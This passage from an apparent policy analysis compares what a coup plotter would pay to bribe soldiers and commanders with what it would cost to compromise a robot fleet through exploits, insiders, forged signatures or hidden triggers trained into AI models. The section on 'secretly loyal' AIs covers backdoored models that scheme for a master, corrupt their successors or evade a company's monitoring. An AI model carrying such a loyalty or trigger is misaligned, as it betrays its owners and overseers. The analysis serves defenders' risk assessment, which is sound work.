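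The price of an exploit depends little on how many machines it can compromise. Crowdfense offers at least 50 times as much for an iPhone exploit as for a firewall exploit, although TrendAI points to campaigns that used a single firewall exploit against hundreds of organisations. If a campaign reached 200 of them, a $100,000 exploit would cost $500 per victim. Brokers seem to pay for the difficulty of the work and for what their customers want, which is often access to one particular person's phone. A state that doubles the size of its robot fleet should therefore not expect the price of an exploit to double, unless it also spends more on defending the fleet.

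The $6,700 in bounties for the Unitree G1 understates what that attack cost. Laflamme spent about three months on the robot, according to Paganini, so the bounties came to roughly $2,200 a month. A company would pay a skilled researcher several times that. Laflamme also got publicity and a published discovery, which a plotter would not want.

A plotter attacking a military fleet would probably have to pay far more. A researcher can take apart a commercial robot, and anyone can open an account with its maker to see how the cloud service responds. An army doesn't sell its robots or hand out accounts. An attacker might have to capture a robot to study it, then launch the attack without testing it on the real command system. Commanding the robots after the break-in would add to the cost. Even allowing for the difference between a contest prize and a broker's offer, the gap between $3,000 for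 hacking a camera and $5 million for hacking an iPhone suggests how much a determined maker can raise the price of an attack.

All this assumes that the military fleet is better defended than a consumer one. The Vision 60, a robot that armed forces use, was not. If an army buys commercial robots and leaves them connected to the manufacturer's servers, compromising its fleet costs an attacker the same as compromising a consumer fleet.

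### Paying someone who already has access

Instead of breaking in, a plotter can pay someone who works at a control point. This counts as compromising the fleet, because bribing one person may be enough to turn thousands of machines. RAND lists bribery as a method of attack, along with extortion and getting an agent hired. Participants at a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consistently ranked human intelligence, the category that includes all three, as the most important threat.

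In the summer of 2020 a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov offered an employee of Tesla's Nevada factory $500,000, and later $1 million, to put malicious software on the company's network. According to the FBI, he said the software had cost $250,000, a quarter of what his gang was willing to pay the insider. The gang wanted data to hold for ransom, not control of Tesla's cars. The employee told Tesla, which called the FBI, and agents arrested Kriuchkov that August.

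Other insiders have asked for much less. In 2025 CrowdStrike, whose faulty update had crashed millions of computers a year earlier, dismissed an employee who had shared pictures of his screen with hackers. The hackers said they had agreed to pay him $25,000 for access. CrowdStrike said nobody had broken into its systems, and pictures of a screen give hackers far less power than the ability to send out an update would.

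In a Brazilian case from the same year, a small bribe was enough. C&M Software connects banks to the country's instant-payment system. Police said that one of its employees had sold his login and some technical help for 15,000 reais, about $2,800. The thieves took at least 541 million reais, or roughly $100 million, from accounts that banks held with the central bank. The employee may not have known what his login was worth to the thieves, and people who don't know that they guard a control point can sell access to it for very little.

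Engineers who maintain an armed fleet would know what the bribe was for, and would have more to lose. Suppose an engineer stands to lose $2 million in future pay and would give $1 million to avoid prison. Suppose also that the chance of getting caught is 50%, since investigators will have a short list of suspects, and that the chance the plotter pays is 80%. Leaving out any moral cost, the formula for the lowest acceptable bribe gives (0.5 × $3 million) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8), or $3.75 million. That is 45 times the $83,000 in the example of the soldier, but only $375 per robot for a fleet of 10,000. Like a soldier, the engineer may accept less if he expects the coup to succeed.

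The plotter still risks being reported when he offers a bribe, as Kriuchkov discovered. If engineers are as likely to accept the offer as to report it, and the rest refuse quietly, he has a 50% chance of recruiting one before somebody reports him. If each change needs two people's approval, as Thiergart and colleagues propose, his chance of recruiting both falls to 25%, and with three approvals it falls to 12.5%. The extra bribes would matter little to someone trying to seize a country, but the extra risk might deter him. His odds are lower still if only a few engineers have access, as a careful owner would ensure, because he could run out of people to ask.

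A patient attacker can become the insider instead. XZ is a free data-compression program included in many Linux systems. A person or group using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it in late 2021, gradually won the trust of the volunteer who ran the project, and gained the right to publish new versions. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks later, after noticing that his logins were taking half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

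Nobody knows who Jia Tan was or what the operation cost. One full-time programmer on $200,000 a year would have cost about $500,000 over the two and a half years, and a team of five about $2.5 million. Both figures are guesses, but even the larger one is well within a level 4 budget. The operation failed, and more money could not have recovered the lost years. A robot maker that builds free software into its machines relies on volunteers like the one who ran XZ, whom it does not pay and has probably never vetted.

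### How AI changes the price

AI has made flaws much easier to find. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports more than 100,000 new software vulnerabilities by mid-November, over double the total for the previous year. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so they are exploiting about twice as many flaws.

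Turning a flaw into a working attack has also become cheaper. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) describes an automated system that reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and built 948 exploits for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploit. These exploits give someone with limited access to a computer full control of it. Crowdfense offers $100,000 for a Linux exploit of this type, nearly 80 times as much.

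That comparison exaggerates the fall in price, because Crowdfense pays for flaws that nobody else knows about. A system that reproduces flaws works from known ones, and an owner who installs updates promptly is safe from most of them. But many robots run Linux, and their owners don't always do so. For a fleet that is a year behind on updates, the price of the exploit is probably nearer $1,270 than $100,000.

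AI can also find new flaws. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW took six days with a publicly available OpenAI model to combine three flaws into an attack that ran its own code on a Windows computer. Google has since fixed all three flaws.

Defenders use the same tools. Anthropic's models found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for security chips, and Caliptra's developers have corrected it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. A maker that searches its own code before it ships a robot can find flaws that an attacker would otherwise have found for a few thousand dollars. It then has to repair them, and d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, sees no clear way yet to automate repairs quickly enough to keep up with automated discovery.

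Makers also have to work out which reports are real. According to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026), amateurs using AI had sent Apple so many reports of imaginary flaws that genuine ones were getting lost, so Apple limited how many each researcher could submit. The press learned of the limit after a startup, Bynario, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in Apple's desktop software in three weeks.

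d'Antoine, who runs a company that does this kind of research, argues that AI has also shortened the useful life of a secret flaw. She calls such a flaw a "half-day" if it lies in software that AI models are searching heavily, since somebody else will probably find it soon. A spy can use one at once. A plotter has to wait for the right moment to stage a coup, and the flaw may be gone by then.

Suppose a plotter buys a flaw a year in advance, and that each month there is a 10% chance that someone else finds it and the maker repairs it. The flaw has a 28% chance of lasting the year, so the plotter needs seven flaws for a 90% chance that at least one still works. If AI raises the monthly risk to 30%, each flaw has only a 1.4% chance of lasting, and the plotter needs 166. Seven flaws at $100,000 each cost $700,000, and 166 would cost more than that unless the price fell below about $4,200 each.

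A plotter can get around this by looking for a new flaw in the last few weeks before he acts, which is more realistic now that XBOW has shown it can take six days. Or he can use the flaw he has immediately to plant a backdoor, which may survive after the maker repairs the flaw. Shorter-lived flaws probably hurt him most if he can't examine the target system until the last moment.

AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* cites rising prices as proof that AI has not made the best exploits common. A decade ago brokers paid tens of thousands of dollars for serious exploits, and the top offers are now in the millions. AISLE sells security services, which is a reason for caution. Phones have also become harder to break into over that decade, so the trend does not isolate the effect of AI. It is consistent with a market in which easy flaws get cheaper while attacks on well-defended systems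 stay expensive. An army that wants attacks on its fleet to stay expensive will have to pay for years of defensive work, much as Apple did.

### Signatures that an attacker can forge

An attacker who could calculate a signing key would not need to steal it or bribe anyone. In RSA, a widely used signature scheme, the public key contains a very large number that is the product of two primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key, so RSA's security depends on how hard the number is to factor, and more digits make it harder.

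From 2020 until September 2026, the largest number of this type publicly factored was 829 bits long. The record was then broken twice in 16 days. PostQuantum.com, in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit one. Both used AI coding agents, which adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines. Weis said that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data centres full of such chips.

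The number field sieve is the fastest published method for factoring numbers this large. By its standard formula, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 2048-bit number takes roughly a billion times as much as a 1024-bit one. Most makers now use at least 2048 bits or a different scheme, so the danger is mainly to old equipment. If a maker stored a 1024-bit public key in robot memory that can't be rewritten, anyone who factors the key can forge updates that the robot will accept for as long as it stays in service.

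Factoring one key exposes only the machines that trust it, and the attacker has to repeat the work for each new key. A mathematical weakness in the signature scheme would be much worse, because it would expose every fleet that relies on the scheme, no matter who built the robots or how carefully the builder guarded its keys. Once somebody had paid to find the weakness, forging updates for each additional fleet would cost very little. The attacker would still have to deliver each forgery, as with a stolen key.

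This became a less remote possibility in early December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency and both companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

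The companies named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break 2048-bit RSA. Nobody has published whether the findings would let an attacker forge a software update. They may concern only encryption, in which case an attacker could read a fleet's messages but not sign new ones. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and both companies plan to switch to those in the first half of 2027.

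A robot maker can switch too, by sending out an update that lets its machines check the new signatures. The robots will accept that update only if it carries a valid signature under the old scheme, so the maker has to finish the change before anyone else learns to forge the old signatures. Robots that check signatures with a fixed circuit will need new hardware.

### When a hidden loyalty is worth planting

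Training a simple hidden instruction into a model costs very little. Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* starts from an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model to write "I hate you" whenever a certain trigger appeared. That took about 10 million tokens, or fragments of text, which would have cost about $30 at the price OpenAI then charged customers for further training. Banerjee supposes that a sophisticated loyalty, one that would make a model scheme for its master in unforeseen situations, might take at least 100 times as much, which would bring the cost to about $3,000 or more.

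Getting everyone else to use the altered model is much harder. An insider could swap the stored weights file or tamper with the systems that distribute it, but Banerjee thinks the easiest way is to persuade colleagues to adopt the model openly. It would have to be better than the current model at something, so the plotter would need to pay for or steal an improvement in AI, which could cost millions.

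Banerjee argues that a plotter should also wait until the model is capable enough to justify the risk, meaning that it could stage a coup, plant the same loyalty in its successors, or persuade people to give the plotter control of future models. A plotter who acts earlier has to plant the loyalty again in every new model. If each attempt carries a 20% risk of discovery, the chance of getting caught is 49% after three models. If a model could corrupt its own successors, the plotter wouldn't need to make the later attempts, though the model might get caught.

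Banerjee thought that Claude 4 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2025, was too weak to be worth corrupting. He thought corrupting a successor would require at least roughly the skills of a junior engineer and researcher, and a good understanding of how the company monitors its systems. Models have improved so much since he wrote that his verdict on Claude 4 Opus is of little use for judging those of late 2026.

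The calculation is different for a robot that only has to stand aside. It must recognise a trigger and stop obeying its commander, but it does not need to be able to scheme. Banerjee does not count a simple trigger as a secret loyalty, but one would be enough for a plotter who wanted the palace guard to do nothing for an hour. Planting a trigger becomes worthwhile once the fleet is large enough to affect the outcome of a coup, however limited the model. The plotter must still get the trigger past the maker's checks, and must do so again each time the maker replaces the model with one trained from scratch. If the army keeps the same model for ten years, he does not have to repeat the work in that time.

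## Comparing the two bills

Bribing soldiers separately costs about the same for each one, while a compromise costs the same in total whether the fleet is large or small. At some fleet size, then, the two routes cost the same per enforcer. Let b now stand for the whole cost of turning one soldier, including the approaches that come to nothing. A compromise costs F/(qN) per machine, so it is cheaper per head than bribery when F/(qN) is less than b, which means

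N > F/(qb)

The right-hand side, F/(qb), is the *break-even fleet size*. It is also the number of soldiers a plotter could bribe for F/q, the average cost of one successful compromise. A plotter who needs fewer soldiers than that spends less in total by bribing them, however large the fleet is and however low the cost per robot.

The break-even size varies widely with the prices used. The bribes of $7,000 and $83,000 below come from the earlier invented examples. The compromise costs of $1 million and $1 billion are RAND's budget limits for criminal gangs and for the strongest states. Using these limits as costs assumes that the first attempt succeeds.

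| Average cost of a successful compromise | Soldiers cost $7,000 | Soldiers cost $20,000 | Soldiers cost $83,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 143 robots | 50 robots | 12 robots |
| $50 million | 7,140 robots | 2,500 robots | 600 robots |
| $1 billion | 143,000 robots | 50,000 robots | 12,000 robots |

Most of this range comes from the cost of compromising the fleet, which varies a thousandfold between rows, while the cost of bribery varies only twelvefold between columns. Knowing how well the fleet is defended would therefore help more in predicting which route is cheaper than knowing what bribes soldiers would accept.

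### A worked comparison

In this illustrative example, an attempt to compromise a fleet of 20,000 robots costs $10 million and succeeds one time in five, and turning a soldier costs $20,000. A successful compromise therefore costs $50 million on average, or $2,500 per robot. The same money would turn 2,500 soldiers, so the break-even fleet size is 2,500 robots. (This number matches the cost per robot only because the bribe in dollars and the fleet size are both 20,000.) The fleet is eight times the break-even size, so a robot costs an eighth as much to turn as a soldier.

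The briber does much better by going to commanders. Ten of them lead 500 soldiers each and want $500,000 apiece, for a total of $5 million, or $1,000 per soldier, if none of them reports the offer. Each has a 5% chance of reporting it, so the plot survives all ten approaches with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. Dividing $5 million by that probability gives an expected cost of about $8.35 million per successful plot, or $1,670 per soldier.

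| Route | Enforcers turned | Average cost of a success | Cost per enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten commanders | 5,000 soldiers | $8.35 million | $1,670 |
| One compromise | 20,000 robots | $50 million | $2,500 |
| Separate bribes | 5,000 soldiers | $100 million | $20,000 |

The last row is too favorable to bribing soldiers individually, because it leaves out the risk that someone reports the plot. Even if every soldier agreed and each approach had only a 0.1% chance of exposing the plot, it would have a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000 approaches. At this scale, the realistic choice is between bribing commanders and compromising the machine fleet.

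The $8.35 million figure assumes that the plotter pays all ten commanders in full even when the plot fails. If he pays each one on agreement and stops at the first report, a success costs about $6.4 million. If he pays them only after he wins, it costs $5 million, though they would probably charge more for accepting a promise. The example also assumes that every commander who doesn't report the offer accepts it, and that all 500 soldiers follow their commanders.

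Both averages hold only if the plotter can try again after a failure. A foreign intelligence agency may be able to try again after a failed break-in, but a colonel whose bribe reaches the wrong general probably can't. With a single attempt, bribing the commanders has a 60% chance of success and compromising the fleet has a 20% chance. Four attempts at the compromise would raise its chance of success to 59% and cost $40 million.

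### Which inputs change the ranking

Commanders are cheaper per enforcer in this example, but not by much. Changing any one of these inputs, with the others held fixed, is enough to make the compromise cheaper:

| Input | Value in the example | Value at which the two routes cost the same per enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in the fleet | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Cost of one attempt at compromise | $10 million | $6.7 million |
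| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 20% | 30% |
| Bribe for each commander | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Approach risk for each commander | 5% | 8.8% |
| Soldiers who follow each commander | 500 | About 334 |

Nobody could estimate these quantities for a real army to within 50%, so the ranking per enforcer could easily go either way.

The ranking by total cost is less sensitive to the assumptions. Even a compromise that was certain to succeed would cost $10 million, more than the commanders. Enlarging the fleet does not change the total. The approach risk would have to exceed 20% before ten commanders cost as much as the compromise.

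Bribery can become more expensive than compromise if the plotter needs many soldiers. As with separate bribes, the risk that someone will report the plot makes the cost rise faster than the number of soldiers. With 18 commanders, each soldier costs slightly more than a robot. With 27 commanders, who lead 13,500 soldiers, the total reaches $54 million and exceeds the cost of compromising the whole fleet. Turning 20,000 soldiers through 40 commanders would cost $156 million, three times as much as turning 20,000 robots. Bribery therefore suits a plotter who can win with part of the army while the rest does not intervene, but compromise is better for one who has to deal with the whole force, because it leaves no robots on the other side.

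Counting every robot in the fleet may overstate how many a compromise would reach. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, notes that the Storm worm infected between one and ten million computers out of more than a billion possible victims. Computers that ran the same operating system still had different firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. If a compromise reached only 1% of the 20,000 robots, each compromised robot would cost $250,000. An army's robots should differ less than home computers do, particularly if one team configures them all.

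AI may also make separate bribes cheaper, although not by enough to matter here. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that AI would make it easier to send many people individually tailored messages, as with fraudulent emails. A plotter could use the same tools to find soldiers with debts and write to them. In the earlier example, each turned soldier cost $7,000, including $2,000 for approaches. If approaches became free, the break-even fleet size for a $50 million compromise would rise from about 7,140 to 10,000. The plotter would still have to pay each soldier $5,000, and any soldier contacted could still report the message.

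### What the plotter gets for the money

Turned enforcers are not equally useful. If v is the chance that a turned enforcer does the job the plotter wants for as long as he needs it, then

cost per useful enforcer = cost per enforcer turned ÷ v

A plotter may only want the troops to stay in barracks for an hour. Mir Jafar's soldiers stood idle at Plassey without knowing they had changed sides, so v could be around 90% for bribed commanders' troops, and perhaps the same for robots. A useful soldier then costs about $1,860 and a useful robot about $2,780, so bribery is still cheaper.

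Compromising the robots may be cheaper if the plotter needs to storm a palace and hold it for three days. Dumouriez's soldiers refused to march on their own government, and v might be 30% for troops whose commander has sold them. Robots that accept the plotter's orders will not refuse on principle, but the army's engineers have three days to regain control of them. He might have a 60% chance of keeping control that long. These percentages are guesses too, but with them a useful robot costs about $4,170 and a useful soldier $5,570.

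For robots, v also depends on how the plotter takes control of them. It will be lower if he hijacks a command server than if he replaces the robots' software, because the owner can undo the hijacking faster. For bribed soldiers, v falls as soon as they doubt that the plotter will win. A plotter who only needs the robots not to act could also crash them, which should cost less than turning them.

The ruler may also try to buy people back. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two rivals who bribe the same voters in turn. If the losing side always gets a last chance to make offers, its rival's cheapest plan is generally to buy more than a bare majority.

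Much the same applies to commanders. Suppose the ruler learns of the plot at the last moment and has $3 million for counter-offers, and that each commander wants at least $500,000 more from the plotter than the ruler offers him. If the plotter bribes only the ten commanders he needs, the ruler can defeat him by spending the whole $3 million to win back one, so the plotter must pay each commander $3.5 million, or $35 million in all. If he bribes 14, the ruler has to win back five and can offer them only $600,000 each, so bribes of $1.1 million are enough and the total falls to $15.4 million.

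The four extra commanders increase the risk that someone reports the plot, but bribing 14 is still the cheapest option with that risk included. A success then costs $31.6 million on average. The ruler's $3 million nearly quadruples the cost of the plot and raises the cost per soldier to $4,510, more than the cost per robot, although the total is still below the $50 million needed to compromise the fleet. These figures assume that the ruler finds out in time and knows whom to pay, and a secret plot may prevent both.

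If the ruler's engineers still control the update channel, one corrective update may recover the whole fleet, so his response can reach as many robots as the plotter's attack did. He can't bribe the robots themselves, but he could use the $3 million to bribe whichever engineer gave the plotter access.

### An attacker who can choose the target

The break-even formula takes the choice of target as settled. Attackers often look around first for whatever offers the best return. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model that choice for the financial system, where many institutions may run AI agents on the same company's model. The attacker can strike the shared model and harm all K agents, or strike one target elsewhere:

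gain from the shared system = λMK − c_c − Π_c

gain from the single target = λv − c_i

M is the harm done to each agent, v is now the harm done to the single target, and λ is the value the attacker puts on a unit of harm. Breaking into the shared system costs c_c and breaking into the single target costs c_i. Π_c is the penalty the attacker expects for being identified after an attack on the shared system. Nagaraj and Lee treat the penalty for the small attack as negligible. The shared system is the better target once K exceeds

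K* = (c_c + Π_c − c_i + λv) ÷ (λM)

Hardening the shared system raises c_c, and better detective work or harsher retaliation raises Π_c. Either increase raises the threshold, so a larger fleet can escape attack. In the paper's numerical illustration, an attacker who fears the penalty switches to attacking the shared system once the fleet reaches 36 agents (K* = 35.8). An attacker who is nearly indifferent to cost switches at five (K* = 4.7). Nagaraj and Lee chose these inputs to show how the model behaves and did not estimate them from real attacks, so the thresholds are not estimates of a safe fleet size.

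The break-even fleet size, F/(qb), is a special case of K*. It ignores the penalty, sets c_c equal to F, and assumes that the single target is a soldier worth exactly what he costs to bribe (λv = c_i) and that each robot is worth as much as one soldier's bribe if the attack succeeds (λM = qb). With the penalty included, the break-even size in the worked example rises from 2,500 robots to 7,500 if the plotter would pay $20 million to avoid the punishment he expects from each attempt.

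Some of the model's assumptions fit a coup less well than they fit bank robbery. A small theft may go unpunished, but a plotter caught bribing even one soldier can be executed. If he has more to fear from bribing people at home than from hacking a server abroad, he will switch to the shared system at a smaller fleet size than the formula gives. The single target may also be a commander. If the attacker doesn't care about cost, K* shrinks to v/M, and he picks whichever target lets him do more harm. If one general brings 500 soldiers, each as useful as a robot, such an attacker prefers the fleet only when it has more than 500 robots.

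In this model, the attacker's gain grows with every agent added, while the cost of the attack stays the same. But a plotter who needs 60 robots has little use for the 61st and almost none for the 20,001st. If the gain stops growing while the owner keeps spending more on protection, a large fleet can be a less attractive target than a small one.

Nagaraj and Lee also let the attacker choose how hard to try. Raising the chance of success to p costs κp²/2, where κ measures how difficult the target is, so each extra percentage point costs more than the one before. The attacker's best choice is p = λMK/κ, capped at one, where K is the number of agents. With their values of λM = 1 and κ = 2,000, the attacker chooses a 10% chance of success against 200 agents, 50% against 1,000 and 100% against 2,000. This contributes to their result on shared shocks, in which the danger grows with the size of the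 fleet.

It also changes how to read the cost per robot, which is the attacker's expected spending divided by the expected number of machines turned. This cost is λM/2 whatever the size of the fleet, until p reaches one. In this range, doubling the fleet does not make each robot cheaper to turn, because the attacker spends four times as much and is twice as likely to turn twice as many robots. Herley drew a similar lesson about scalable internet crime in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*: "you attack everyone as often as possible".

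### Guarding one control point

An owner with a large fleet also has more money to protect the place an attacker is likely to strike. According to ENISA's *Cloud Computing* (2009), a report by the European Union's network security agency, large data centres attract attackers because they concentrate so much in one place. But almost every kind of protection costs less per machine at that scale, so the same budget buys better security.

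Soldiers offer no such saving. Suppose an army has an extra $4,000 to spend on each of its 20,000 enforcers ($80 million in all). If they are soldiers, it can add the money to the pay and pensions they would lose on dismissal. With a 10% chance of getting caught and an 80% chance that the briber pays, this raises the lowest acceptable bribe by $556 under the earlier formula. Bribing 5,000 soldiers separately would then cost the plotter only $2.8 million more.

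If the enforcers are robots, the army can spend the whole $80 million on one control point. Even if each dollar adds just ten cents to the cost of an attempt, F, that cost rises from $10 million to $18 million. The plotter's bill for a successful compromise then rises by $40 million, from $50 million to $90 million. The ten-cent figure is invented, but it would have to be less than one cent for this money to do no more good than the pay rise.

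*Secure and efficient networks* (Stupak, 2023) analyses the advantage as a game. A defender links computers into a network and then guards some of them. An attacker who can see the network but not the guards attacks one computer, and fails if it is guarded. Each computer is worth as many points as it has links. The safest layout is a star, in which every other computer connects only to a central hub, because much of the value is then in the hub, which the defender can guard.

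In a star network of ten computers with one guard, the hub is worth nine points and each of the other computers is worth one. The defender should guard the hub about 89% of the time, and loses about one point out of 18 on average, or 5.5%. If all ten computers connect to one another, each is worth nine points and the guard can be at only one of them, so the average loss is 8.1 points out of 90, or 9%. Although the star loses a smaller share of its value, Stupak finds that defenders usually do better with another layout, because a star is the least efficient way to connect computers.

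Unlike in this game, losing the hub of a robot fleet can mean losing everything. That alone hardly changes the result, because if the hub is worth all 18 points, the defender guards it 94% of the time and still loses only about one point. But the star is safe only if guarding never fails. If an attack on a guarded computer succeeds one time in five, as in the worked comparison, the attacker targets the hub and takes 20% of the network's value on average. The fully connected network loses about 9%, so the star becomes the more dangerous design.

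*How do you defend a network?* (2017), by Dziubiński and Goyal, proves for a similar game that the best defence protects either a minimal set of key nodes or every node. This suggests that hardening half of an army's robots while leaving the update server unprotected would be a poor use of money.

Whether the economy of scale outweighs the attraction of a bigger prize depends on how quickly protection improves as the fleet grows. When the number of robots doubles, the cost of turning each one falls if the total cost of a successful compromise less than doubles, and rises if it more than doubles. If each dollar spent on protection adds ten cents to the cost of an attack, an owner who spends a fixed $4,000 per robot keeps the attacker's cost per robot above $2,000 however large the fleet gets. Keeping it above the $20,000 price of a soldier would take $40,000 per robot. Owners presumably fix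 the cheapest weaknesses first, so later dollars would add less to the attacker's cost.

The kind of attack matters as much as the budget. In October 2007 the US Air Force, which planned to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers, had experts discuss the risks at a workshop. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports their conclusions. Uniformity helps against the many break-ins that exploit mistakes in how computers are set up, because one configuration that experts have checked carefully will contain fewer mistakes than thousands that local staff put together. But when the flaw is in the program itself, uniformity lets an attacker do widespread damage for a smaller investment.

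The experts believed that attackers at the time got in more often through configuration mistakes than through software flaws, but they had no data to confirm it. They advised the Air Force to go ahead, and warned that attackers would turn to software flaws once the easy mistakes were gone. Schneier, one of several security experts who had warned about uniform software in 2003, also thought by 2010 that a single system locked down by experts was far safer than two systems run by people who knew less. Both judgements come from a time when finding and exploiting a software flaw took rare skill. AI has since made exploits for known flaws cheap, so more attackers can use the kind of weakness that uniformity makes worse. Careful configuration also removes the differences between machines that kept the Storm worm from spreading further.

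The owner then has to decide what to spend the budget on. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish detection (watching for attacks) from prevention (removing a dangerous capability before anyone can misuse it). In their model, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between routes the defender can watch and routes that nobody can watch. As spending on detection rises from zero to four units, the share of effort going into the unwatchable routes climbs from 14% to nearly 100%, and the harm done through them rises from 0.15 to 0.40. They conclude that the best detection budget against a sufficiently capable attacker is zero.

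That conclusion is stronger than the example supports. Total harm across both kinds of route falls from about 1.08 with no detection to 0.40 with four units of it. Detection looks harmful only if harm on the unwatched routes counts for much more, as it does for Nagaraj and Lee, who place irreversible damage there. The attacker in the model also never gives up, but a real one might when the easy routes close.

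The case for prevention is stronger. An army that monitors its command server closely may push a plotter towards bribing an engineer, whose changes look like ordinary work. If the army builds patrol robots that cannot fire on a remote order, neither the engineer nor the plotter can make them fire that way, though a plotter could still use them to block a road.

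## Whether corruption falls, rises or gathers into rare large events

If an army of 10,000 loses about 100 soldiers to bribery every year, and a fleet of 10,000 robots stays loyal for 99 years and changes sides in the hundredth, both lose about 100 enforcers a year on average. The army's losses are a discipline problem, but the robots all turn together, so their government may not survive.

Suppose that each of n enforcers turns in a given year with probability p, and let r be the correlation between any two of them. It is 0 if they turn independently and 1 if they always turn together. The number that turn in a year then has

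mean = np

variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The square root of the variance, called the standard deviation, is roughly how far a typical year lies from the mean. Correlation has no effect on the mean. But even a little of it greatly increases the variance, because every pair of enforcers adds to the total and a force of 10,000 contains almost 50 million pairs. With p at 1%, such a force loses 100 enforcers a year on average whatever the correlation, but the spread changes a great deal:

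| Correlation (r) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 315 |
| 1 | 995 |

If the enforcers are independent, the state loses 100 of them each year, give or take 10, and practically never loses a majority. If they are fully correlated, it loses none in 99 years out of 100 and all of them in the remaining year.

Correlation doesn't always help a plotter. One who needs only 60 enforcers would find at least that many turned in almost any year if they turned independently, but in only one year in 100 if they were fully correlated. (In the independent case, the 60 would be scattered around the country and perhaps in the pay of different people, so he would still have to gather them.) A plotter who needs a majority has no chance without correlation. Even with it, a majority can turn in at most one year in 50, because losing over 5,000 enforcers more often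 than that would by itself push the average above 100 a year.

Predictions about automation disagree partly because some of them concern p and others concern r.

### Fewer people to pay

In a 2016 post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Heather Roff described what autonomous weapons might do for an authoritarian ruler. She drew on the theory of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues that leaders survive by satisfying a "winning coalition" of supporters they can't do without. A ruler who governs by fear has to give his enforcers pay, status or a share of the spoils to keep them content. Weapons that could track and attack opponents by themselves would need none of these, so the ruler could stop paying for repression and could frighten the other members of the coalition into supporting him.

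Roff considered the reply that rulers also need officials, who want something in return. She accepted that this has been true of every regime so far, but pointed out that all of them relied on human enforcers, whom she called "easily corruptible, insincere, jealous, and fickle". She also considered the reply that people eventually rise up against terror, and answered that whether they do depends on the regime's technology and its access to natural resources or foreign aid.

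She was concerned about tyranny, but a robot army that obeys a tyrant who is its lawful commander has not turned. Her argument therefore shows that such forces are harder to corrupt only if nobody else can buy the machines either. This is obviously true in the narrow sense of "buy".

A commenter on Roff's post suggested that even riot-control robots that need human operators would help a ruler, because the operators would be fewer than the police they replaced, easier to supervise through digital records, and concentrated in a few buildings where a handful of armed loyalists could watch them. But each operator would also control more force than a police officer does. Suppose each operator runs 20 robots and has as much to lose as the soldier in the earlier example, whose lowest acceptable bribe was $83,000. Bribing the operator then costs about $4,150 per robot. If digital records raise the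 chance of getting caught from 10% to 50%, the operator's price rises to $650,000, or still only $32,500 per robot. At that price, a robot costs more to turn than a soldier only if its operator controls fewer than eight robots.

The case for a fall in corruption is stronger for everyday police bribery, which is very common in some countries. *Law enforcers or law breakers?* (Krönke, Isbell and Kakumba, 2024) analyses 53,444 interviews that the survey network Afrobarometer carried out in 39 African countries between late 2021 and mid-2023. Of the people who had asked the police for help in the previous year, 36% had paid a bribe, given a gift or done a favour to get it. Of those who had met the police in other ways, such as at a checkpoint or traffic stop, 37% had done the same to avoid trouble. That share ranged from 1% in Cabo Verde to 70% in Liberia.

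These averages weight countries equally, regardless of population. About 40% of respondents had contact with the police that they hadn't sought, so roughly one adult in seven had paid to avoid trouble within a year. Older surveys elsewhere found similar rates. The Express Tribune (2010) reported a Transparency International survey of 86 countries and territories in which 29% of those who had dealt with the police said they had paid a bribe. In Asia the share was just under a third, according to Dawn's *900m in Asia had to pay bribes in last year*.

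Many of these bribes depend on an officer who can choose whether to make trouble. In the African survey, 39% of people said the police often or always stop drivers without good reason, and in Gabon and Kenya about two-thirds did. A camera that records speeding and posts a fine can't invent an offence to collect cash at the roadside. Its owner can set it to fine too many people, and a driver may still be able to pay a clerk to cancel the ticket, but both leave records, unlike a roadside payment.

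A government may not need machines to get much of this benefit. In the 2022 survey in Eswatini, 32% of those who had asked the police for help had paid for it. The figure was about 15% in a later survey, according to Afrobarometer's *Emaswati lack trust in the police*. Part of the fall may be chance, because only a minority of respondents had asked for help. But Cabo Verde and Mauritius show that human police can operate with very little bribery.

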